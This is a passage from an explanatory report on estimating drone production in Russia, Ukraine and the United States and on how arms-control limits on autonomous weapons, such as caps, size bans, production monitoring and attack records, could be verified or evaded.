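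For 2023, the launch estimate is about two and a half times the minimum from serial numbers. The much larger gap between 2023 and 2026 probably reflects real growth, since the factory, its housing and the Russian attacks all grew too. The last two rows don't necessarily conflict, because they may cover different models. Totals also depend on whether decoys are counted. Ukrainian intelligence once put Russian output at just over 5,000 long-range drones a month, of which only 2,700 were armed Geran-2s.

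This growth doesn't show that Gerans choose their own targets. Most fly to preset coordinates, and Russia could make 20 times as many without changing that. Wreckage is more informative than production counts, because investigators who find a serial number can also look for a camera, a computer and an antenna, and compare them with those on earlier drones. By July 2023, for example, recovered Gerans had Russian-made airframes and a new warhead containing tungsten balls.

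### What the United States has ordered and received

The United States publishes much more about its purchases, but the totals are still easy to misread. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but disclosed few quantities. Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, became part of a new office for unmanned systems in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

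ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) breaks down the $782 million in 2026 deliveries into more than 24,000 systems for defending against drones, over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 1,300 attack drones. Attack drones were about 5 percent of the systems delivered. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start work by October 2027. The name indicates that the department wants more autonomy, but a reader can't tell from it whether people will approve each target.

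The largest purchases come under Drone Dominance, a program of about $1 billion that tests small attack drones in competitions called Gauntlets and orders from the best performers. Under the original plan, described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025), orders would rise from 30,000 drones in the first phase to 150,000 in the last, while the price per drone fell from $5,000 to $2,300. The program's website now gives an aim of more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

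| Measure | Drones |
|---|---|
| First order, as announced | 30,000 |
| First order, placed by June 2026 | 20,000 |
| First order, placed by 25 August 2026 | 22,320 |
| First order, delivered by 25 August 2026 | 13,440 |
| Planned second order | About 60,000 |
| Aim for the whole program by 2027 | More than 200,000 |

The June figure comes from Breaking Defense (2026), and the August figures come from Roblin (2026), *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Harper (2026) reported the plan for the second order in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

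An outsider who relied on the announcement in August would have put the number of drones delivered at more than twice the true figure. The military could not necessarily use the drones that had been delivered, either. Roblin found that three manufacturers' drones were still awaiting inspection. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon had formally accepted only 1,040 of the 2,400 drones shipped by Neros, the company furthest ahead. Tech Times attributes the missing 10,000 orders to the lack of a contract for the third-placed company. That can't be the full explanation, because Roblin puts each company's contract at between 1,500 and 3,000 drones.

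These drones are designed for pilots. The top scorer in the first competition is steered by a pilot over a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long. According to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026), the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros after the second competition. Neros says its winning model has terminal guidance that flies the drone to an "operator-selected target". People therefore still choose the targets when the United States buys more than ten thousand drones, as they do for Ukraine's millions.

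### Motors, batteries, cameras and computers

Outsiders can also follow the trade in parts. A drone with four rotors needs four motors, so a state that can obtain only 4 million motors can build at most 1 million such drones. The true number will be lower if some motors go to spares, farming drones or hobbyists, or if another part runs short, as sheet metal did for the V-1.

American companies faced a similar shortage in 2026. Roblin thinks deliveries were late probably because companies lacked motors, batteries, chips and other parts that met American rules against Chinese components. Counting motors alone could overstate American output if a shortage of batteries or chips was delaying assembly. IDGA's *Drone Dominance Program Explained* reports that suppliers will have to meet full domestic traceability requirements by August 2027. That should give the Pentagon a good record of where the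 parts came from, but outsiders may not see it.

Russia and Ukraine rely heavily on Chinese parts, so Chinese export records could help outsiders estimate both countries' output. But Paddy Ginn, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, points out that manufacturers can buy motors, batteries, processors and flight controllers lawfully from separate suppliers. Outsiders can't tell from a shipment of motors whether the buyer makes weapons. Sellers can also send parts through a third country, which would make one country's imports look too high and another's too low.

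Outsiders can't tell from most of a drone's parts whether it finds its own targets. A piloted drone can use the same motors and batteries as an autonomous one. Both may also need a camera, since pilots and target-recognition software can both rely on images of the target.

Figures for onboard computers are more informative. Suppose a state obtains 4 million motors but only 20,000 small computers capable of recognising vehicles in video. It could build a million drones, but at most 20,000 could use that kind of computer to recognise vehicles. Outsiders can treat this as an upper limit if the state has no stockpile, secret supplier or suitable chip of its own. They can't tell from it how many of the 20,000 choose targets, because terminal guidance can use the same computer to follow a vehicle that a pilot has marked.

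Purchases of control-link parts can indicate how many drones a state plans to fly by remote control. A remotely piloted drone needs either a radio receiver and a video transmitter or a fibre-optic connection, and usually destroys them when it explodes. If a state buys 1 million airframes but enough link parts for only 200,000, it probably doesn't intend to fly the other 800,000 by remote control. Those drones might choose their own targets, but they could also follow preset routes, as most Gerans do.

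Outsiders may also learn little from the parts bought today about what the finished drone will do next year. Ginn contrasts drones with Kalashnikov rifles, which carry a permanent serial number on their core component. A drone's owner can replace its airframe, radio, flight controller or software separately. A state could buy 20,000 drones for pilots to fly and later install software that selects targets, without importing anything more.

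### How much a production figure should change one's mind

High production volume alone is weak evidence that a state has adopted fully autonomous targeting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of adoption at 30 percent. The analyst also thinks that 90 percent of states with such targeting would mass-produce drones, as would 70 percent of similar states without it. Learning that the state mass-produces drones should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 36 percent.

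In a hypothetical group of 100 such states, 30 have fully autonomous targeting, and 27 of those mass-produce drones. Of the 70 without it, 49 also mass-produce drones. This makes 76 mass producers, of which 27, or about 36 percent, have fully autonomous targeting. Learning that a state mass-produces drones should therefore raise the analyst's estimate only from 30 to about 36 percent.

Better evidence of mass production can't raise the estimated probability of autonomy any further. An analyst might find such evidence in satellite images, then in leaked documents and then in trade records. These sources make the production estimate more reliable, but they all support the same fact. If the analyst wrongly counted each source as new evidence of autonomy, the estimated probability would climb to 48 percent.

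The result depends on the 70 percent figure, which is reasonable for a country with many pilots, as the Ukrainian and American purchases suggest. For a small armed group with few pilots, mass production might be only 20 percent likely without autonomy. The same evidence would then raise the estimate from 30 to about 66 percent. That estimate may still be too high if the group could send its drones to preset coordinates.

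Now suppose the analyst finds a signal that is 80 percent likely if a state has fully autonomous targeting and 10 percent likely if it doesn't. One possible signal is a large number of weapons combined with few trained operators and few control links. Of the 30 imagined states with fully autonomous targeting, 24 would show the signal, as would 7 of the other 70. A state that shows it therefore has a 77 percent chance (24 of 31) of having fully autonomous targeting.

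The analyst shouldn't add the 36 percent result to this one, because the signal already includes the large number of weapons. The 10 percent figure also depends on outsiders being able to count operators and control links fairly well. If they miss so many that 40 percent of states without autonomy seem to show the signal, the signal raises the estimate only to 46 percent.

### Evidence about operators, links and software

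Outsiders can look for signs of drone operators in recruitment campaigns like Russia's, training schools and the organisation of military units. It is harder to establish that a state is short of trained operators. About 100 American military operators flew the drones in the first Gauntlet after only two hours of training on each system, according to IDGA. Combat surely takes more practice, and some of those operators may have flown drones before. But if soldiers can learn a new model that quickly, a state with few drone schools might still find pilots when it needs them.

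Launch sites show how many drones a force can send at once, which matters more for the ratio of weapons to operators than annual output does. The War Zone's *Russia Is Expanding Its Long Range Strike Drone Network* describes satellite images of a site in Russia's Oryol region that reportedly has 16 launch positions. Some sites can reportedly store more than 1,000 drones. Assuming each of the 16 positions could launch a drone every ten minutes, the site would launch 96 an hour and take more than ten hours to launch 1,000. Treating the whole store as a single attack would therefore greatly overestimate how many drones need a target at once.

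During an attack, receivers near the front can pick up control signals and video. Many transmissions suggest that people are flying the drones or at least watching them, though the drones might still be selecting their own targets under supervision. A lack of transmissions is also ambiguous, because fibre-optic drones emit no radio signals and drones on preset routes don't need any. It is stronger evidence of autonomy if the drones also change targets in response to events and the wreckage contains neither an antenna nor a cable.

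Wreckage can provide the strongest evidence, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike, because investigators can examine the link, the computer and sometimes the software. But encryption could hide the code, and a drone that reaches its target may leave little to examine. The recovered drones may also be unrepresentative, as the V-2 fragments were because they did not include any from the test rockets. Finding target-selecting software in six recovered drones would show that the system exists, but not how many other drones have it.

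Purchasing documents are easier to obtain, at least in the United States. The second phase of Drone Dominance included a push for more autonomy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II*. "Autonomy" could mean anything from navigating without GPS to choosing a target, so the detailed requirements are more informative than the term. A requirement that a drone keep flying towards a marked vehicle after losing its link would be evidence of terminal guidance. A requirement that it search an area and attack targets no operator had selected would be much stronger evidence of autonomous targeting, even in an order for only 50 drones.

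## Could limits on numbers help verify an agreement on autonomous weapons?

An agreement that bans autonomous weapons but allows piloted ones is hard to verify, because a software update can let a piloted drone choose its own targets. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it "virtually impossible" for an inspection to confirm in advance that a weapon can't attack autonomously. Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, expects armed forces to refuse to show inspectors their control software. Even if they allowed this, they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

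Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, write that a state can update software on a large scale far more easily than it can build more missiles or uranium enrichment plants. They suggest that states might one day monitor software continuously for changes, or build a weapon's permitted functions into its hardware.

Inspectors could check a limit on numbers without knowing what a drone's software does, because they could count the drones. A factory is also much harder to hide than code.

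### What a limit on numbers could prevent

Russell argued for limiting quantities in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A group with a few dozen drones gains little from making them autonomous, he said, because it "may as well have human pilots". Autonomy becomes essential only when an attacker wants to use tens of thousands at once. He drew a comparison with chemical weapons, whose recipes are easy to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention hasn't stopped everyone from making small amounts, but he credited it with preventing mass production.

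States have also limited things they could observe when their real concern was something they couldn't. Scharre and Lamberth note that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A treaty covering only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify.

A limit on the number of drones could work in the same way against mass killing, but it would do much less to keep people in charge of choosing targets. A state with only 100 drones could let all of them choose their own targets, and an inspector who counted them correctly would find no violation.

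### How inspectors counted tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, limited the main weapons that either side would need for a large invasion. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, the limits for each bloc included 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

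Verification began with each state declaring which weapons it held and where. Inspectors then visited military units and compared the weapons they found with the declaration. They could also request challenge inspections and watch the destruction of surplus weapons, while satellites gave another view of the forces. A joint group of the member states handled disputes. The treaty text published by the OSCE, a European security organisation, has separate protocols for exchanging information, getting rid of surplus weapons and carrying out inspections.

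If a regiment declared 90 tanks and inspectors counted 110, the difference would be evidence of a breach, or at least something the state had to explain. The inspectors wouldn't need to know what orders the crews had or how the tanks' software worked.

The rules were designed for weapons with fixed bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* defines a military airfield as a permanent complex that routinely launches and recovers at least six combat aircraft or helicopters. A team that launches drones from the edge of a wood doesn't have an airfield under this definition.

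The treaty's definitions also work badly for small drones. *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles* (Altmann and Suter, 2023) notes that a battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes, but combat aircraft and helicopters had no minimum weight. An armed quadcopter could therefore count as a combat helicopter. Ukraine received about 3 million FPV drones in 2025. If each had counted as an attack helicopter, deliveries at the year's average rate would have reached the limit of 2,000 for a whole bloc in about six hours.

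### How inspectors watched a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, eliminated an entire category of missiles. This made a breach easy to recognise, because finding even one banned missile after the destruction deadline would prove it. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles, inspected each other's stocks and watched the missiles being destroyed.

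They also monitored production permanently. Starting thirty days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's territory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where a factory had assembled missiles that the treaty banned. The Soviet inspectors went to a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both groups lived outside the factory gates and checked the vehicles that came out.

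Inspection at Votkinsk was complicated because the plant still made intercontinental missiles, which the treaty allowed. Inspectors had to make sure that a missile inside a railway car wasn't a banned type. The United States built a large X-ray machine called CargoScan that let them check an image of the missile as the car passed through.

Even this arrangement took time to settle, though it covered only one plant on each side and relations between the two governments were improving. The governments signed a detailed agreement on equipment and procedures in December 1989, a year and a half after the treaty took effect. In March 1990 they argued over whether CargoScan was ready for use, and a missile left the plant during the dispute, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

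Monitoring at the gates could continue until 2001. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of the treaty, the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019. Inspectors at one factory can be certain about what leaves it, but a state can still build a banned weapon somewhere else.

### Why small drones are harder to count

Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, observes that older treaties mostly limited weapons that inspectors could clearly identify. Tanks and long-range missiles are large and expensive and have no ordinary civilian use. States make them in a few specialised plants, keep them for years and can't easily turn them into something else.

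Many small drones have none of these features. A drone that sprays crops can carry a bomb instead, and a soldier can remove the bomb before an inspection. In Ukraine, both armies have converted commercial camera drones to drop small explosive charges. Alwardt concludes that in some cases outsiders may not be certain a drone is military until someone has used it as a weapon.

Drones also don't stay in storage for long during a war. An army that holds 100,000 drones and uses 11,000 a day replaces its whole stock about every nine days, so a declaration of its holdings would be out of date before inspectors finished checking it.

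Large numbers are less of a problem for inspectors at a known factory. A plant that makes a million drones a year produces about 2,740 a day. If a lorry holds 500, five or six lorries leave the plant each day, and a small team could check them. An X-ray machine like CargoScan could show each drone's motors, battery and circuit board, but not whether its software chooses targets.

### Five possible rules

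A treaty could limit armed drones in several ways. The table shows how each rule would work and how someone might get around it.

| Rule | What inspectors count or check | What a breach looks like | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on armed drones | Drones in military stores | More drones than the cap allows | Keep them unarmed or call them civilian |
| Ban on small anti-personnel types | Size, weight and explosive charge | Any armed drone below the minimum size | Build slightly larger drones, or add the charge later |
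| Declared production | Factory output and serial numbers | A secret plant or an unregistered drone | Assemble drones in small workshops |
| Minimum number of operators and control links | Trained crews, ground stations and receivers | Far more drones than people could control | List operators who don't fly, or fit links that the software ignores |
| Controls on civilian products | Large orders and buyers' identities | An unreported bulk order | Split orders between sellers and front companies |

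The hardest decision about a cap is where to set it. The United States wants more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027, and Ukraine uses millions a year. A cap they would accept might have to be in the hundreds of thousands or more, but Russell worries about attacks with tens of thousands. A cap also limits the total stock rather than the number of drones that can attack together. Altmann and Suter propose caps only as a last resort, if states won't agree to ban autonomous weapons, ban or limit swarms, or set minimum sizes. They also mention a "swarm score" that would combine the number of drones with their combat power, but inspectors couldn't calculate it from a warehouse full of drones without knowing how many would fly together.

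A ban on small anti-personnel drones has a better chance, because few armies depend on the smallest types. Altmann and Suter's 2021 database included 24 armed drones no larger than two metres across, but none smaller than 20 centimetres. Banning armed drones under two metres would remove weapons armies already use, including most FPV drones, while banning only those under 20 centimetres would mostly affect future weapons.

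In Boston in 2019, Russell discussed a similar compromise with supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They considered banning autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive charge. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is a precedent. It banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams after a Russian engineer invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russell says that ban has roughly held.

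A minimum size would help by making a mass attack bulkier. Russell imagines a million weapons, each a few centimetres across, in one shipping container. If each drone had to be 50 centimetres across and took up a space 15 centimetres high, about 1,800 would fit in a large container, and a million would need about 560. At 20 centimetres across and 6 centimetres high, about 28,000 would fit. The smaller limit, which armies would accept more easily, would therefore still allow someone to hide a very large attack. Russell also fears that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons, that a black market would develop, and that a partial ban would make it normal for machines to choose whom to kill.

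Inspectors could check declared production with the methods used at Votkinsk, and an agreement could also require every armed drone to carry a registered serial number. Outsiders already use serial numbers to estimate output, but under such an agreement the state would have to explain them. An armed drone found anywhere without a registered number would be evidence of a breach.

Alwardt warns that examining large numbers of drones one by one would overwhelm inspectors. Random sampling could partly solve this problem. If 1 percent of the drones in a warehouse are unregistered, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the warehouse holds 10,000 drones or a million. But inspectors can sample only the drones that the state lets them see.

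Inspectors could also compare the number of drones a state has made with the number it has left. In peacetime the two figures should nearly match. During a war, a state that uses 4 million drones a year and can't document what happened to 5 percent of them has 200,000 unaccounted for. Those drones may all have crashed, or the state may be hiding some of them.

Requiring a minimum number of operators per drone would come closest to addressing the real concern, but a military can store far more drones than it has pilots, even if a person flies each one. To be useful, the rule would have to apply to the number of drones in the air at once, which an inspector at a storage depot can't see.

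In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell proposes a different physical check, which is to require that remotely piloted weapons have no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. An inspector could look for such a connection without reading the software. This separation would be a good safeguard for drones that fire guns or drop bombs. But many attack drones explode on impact, so software could choose a target and fly into it without sending a firing signal.

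Russell's controls on civilian products are aimed mainly at armed groups. Manufacturers would check who their customers are, limit where drones can fly and install hardware kill switches. Governments would watch for people buying parts in bulk or setting up assembly lines. Russell told Crowder that people can defeat any computer security measure but that they are still useful. Reporting rules would need sellers to share information, because if sellers only had to report orders of 500 or more, someone who wanted 10,000 drones could avoid a report by placing 21 smaller orders. These controls could slow a small group, but they wouldn't stop a government that owns or protects the manufacturer.

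### A breakout in three weeks

Breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance with an agreement to a banned capability. For example, a treaty might allow each state 50,000 armed drones and ban autonomous ones. A state could declare 45,000 piloted drones, and inspectors could confirm the number. The same state could also have 100,000 civilian drones on farms, in delivery companies and in shops, all strong enough to carry a small explosive charge.

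The state then decides to break the treaty. Its technicians need ten minutes to install target-selecting software on each military drone, or 7,500 hours in total. Working ten hours a day, 500 technicians finish on the second day. Another 500 workers convert the civilian drones. At an hour per drone, they complete 5,000 a day and finish in 20 days. The state now has 145,000 autonomous weapons, nearly three times the number of armed drones it is allowed.

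If inspectors make surprise visits at random times, on average every 90 days, the chance that at least one visit falls within a given 20-day period is only about 20 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, they would have to visit about every nine days on average. They would also have to visit the right workshops.

The example may make breakout look too easy. The state needs 100,000 explosive charges, and perhaps as many small computers if the civilian drones can't already recognise targets. It also needs software that works on several types of drone. Without testing a large attack, it risks many of the drones crashing or attacking the wrong targets, but other countries may notice a test.

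Counting parts could give better warning than counting airframes. Alwardt suggests regulating the components essential to a weapon's military abilities. Fuzes and specially made warheads have few civilian uses, so a large unexplained order would be suspicious. But a state could arm drones with grenades and mortar bombs it already has, so this check might miss much of the conversion of civilian drones into weapons.

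A cap still slows breakout. A state with a million military drones could make them autonomous with software alone, while the state in the example needs weeks of physical work to get even 145,000. Those weeks could be enough for other countries to protest, move air defences or prepare to retaliate, but only if somebody noticed the workshops early.

### Banning all armed drones

For verification, Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, including remotely piloted ones. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and missile mounts under the wings. They wouldn't have to find out who controls a weapon, because it would be illegal regardless.

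Altmann accepts that it is too late for this ban. In 2024 around 40 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft, and around 30 were developing or producing them. The war in Ukraine has since made drones even more important. The ban would be much harder to verify for small aircraft than for large ones. A mounting point on a wing is fairly easy to recognise, but a camera drone may need only a simple clip to hold a grenade.

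### Records that show a person was in control

Altmann and a fellow physicist, Mark Gubrud, proposed another approach in 2013. Their treaty would allow remotely controlled weapons but require a responsible person to control every attack. States would keep records that investigators could check later:

1. The control station records the video and other data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands before and during the attack. It also records the names of the operator and commander. The weapon separately records when it fires.
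2. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The control station sends its code to the weapon immediately after the attack. The weapon stores it, which helps to show that the two had a working link.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure connection. The state keeps the full records.
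5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of the records. It calculates their codes again and checks that they match.

A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks can't keep the code, so it would send its information to the control station before impact, and the station would store both codes. This is a weaker check because the state then holds all the evidence in one place.

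The scheme protects wartime secrets at first, because no one can tell from the codes where a drone flew or what its camera saw. Secrecy becomes a problem later, when the state has to hand over the original records, because even a year-old video could reveal how a unit works or show an unlawful strike. Altmann says it is unknown whether states will agree to release their records.

A matching code shows that nobody changed the record after the code was made, but the record could have been misleading from the start. A state could film an operator pressing a button after software had already chosen the target. It could also simply leave its autonomous attacks out of the system. Investigators therefore need their own list of attacks, compiled from wreckage, witnesses or satellite images, so that they can ask for the record of a particular strike. If they choose only from the codes a state has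 supplied, they won't find attacks it didn't record. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

Ukraine may fly around 19,400 strike missions a day, or about 7 million a year, but investigators could check a random sample of the records. Altmann expects the extra cost to be small because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. This seems more plausible for a large drone flown from a base than for a cheap FPV drone flown from a trench.

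Such records would also be useful without a ban on autonomous weapons, because they would show how long an operator looked at each target. If the operator approved 50 targets in a row after three seconds each, the records could reveal that nobody had really checked them, even if all the codes matched.

### Checking weapons after an attack

Kallenborn wants arms control to focus on how states use drones rather than how many they produce. Nuclear weapons require special materials and equipment, but hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home. Kallenborn would watch how massed drones behave during an attack and examine the drones afterwards.

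A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, photographs and video. Investigators can also trace its parts and work out how its hardware and software fit together. Kallenborn considers the inability to receive commands strong evidence that a drone is autonomous, and the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that it isn't. But a drone on a preset route may not need to receive commands, and the Israeli Harpy could find and attack radars in the early 1990s, long before such chips existed.

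Encryption is a serious obstacle. The Russians hadn't encrypted the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones, but they may encrypt the next version. A treaty could require states to give investigators the decryption keys for captured drones, but those keys might reveal how to jam or deceive the drones still in use. Some drones can also destroy their own data.

During a war, the enemy usually collects a weapon's wreckage first. It has a reason to accuse the side that used the weapon, and may want to keep what it learns secret so that it can exploit it. Independent investigators would need early access and a record of who had handled each part. Kallenborn suggests combining this evidence with intercepted orders, military training and public policies.

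Checks after use and limits on numbers would address different dangers. Wreckage from a single strike can show that software chose the target, which a count of drones could not. But if a state launches 50,000 autonomous drones at a city in one night, investigators will arrive too late to protect it. Kallenborn expects punishing violations to deter some states, but not to prevent every use.

### When arms control has lasted

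Scharre and Lamberth studied agreements from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They found that agreements last longer when the weapon isn't uniquely useful, the rule is simple, few countries have to take part, and each can see whether the others comply. Fear that an enemy will respond in kind restrains states more than the threat of legal consequences.

Arms agreements don't always need formal inspections. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships but had no verification rules, perhaps because states could see each other building such large ships. Small drones, by contrast, are cheap, useful and hard to see, and dozens of countries would have to comply with a limit on them.

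Complete bans have also tended to last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. States tried to restrict how submarines attacked merchant ships and how aircraft bombed cities, but those limits collapsed in wartime. A rule that lets armies keep their drones as long as a person controls each attack has a similar weakness, because when jamming cuts the link, a commander has to choose between losing the drone and letting it continue without human control.

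Complicated limits have worked in treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, but those treaties had only two parties and applied to peacetime stocks. A cap on drones between two rivals at peace is therefore more plausible than a worldwide cap during a war. A ban on very small armed drones seems even more promising, because the rule is simple and armies have less to give up. States would have to agree to it soon, before such weapons prove useful.

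Robert Trager, a political scientist, doubts that major powers would accept even this kind of restraint if autonomous weapons could do things that no other weapon can. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he argues that major powers accept weak verification only when missing a violation wouldn't threaten them much. They could tolerate a weakly verified ban on biological weapons because they also had nuclear weapons. He would first try to stop advanced autonomous weapons from spreading, and then build norms against using them. But software is easy to copy, and the Nvidia computers in the Russian drones from Zaporizhzhia suggest that it is hard to keep small processors from a determined buyer.

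Recent proposals have focused more on how the weapons behave than on how many exist. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for separate rules on AI-powered autonomous weapons, partly because they may misidentify targets in unfamiliar conditions. The drafts from the Geneva talks concentrate on human control and predictable effects. An inspector couldn't verify human control or predictable effects by counting drones, so an agreement that also limited numbers would need a separate rule to do so.
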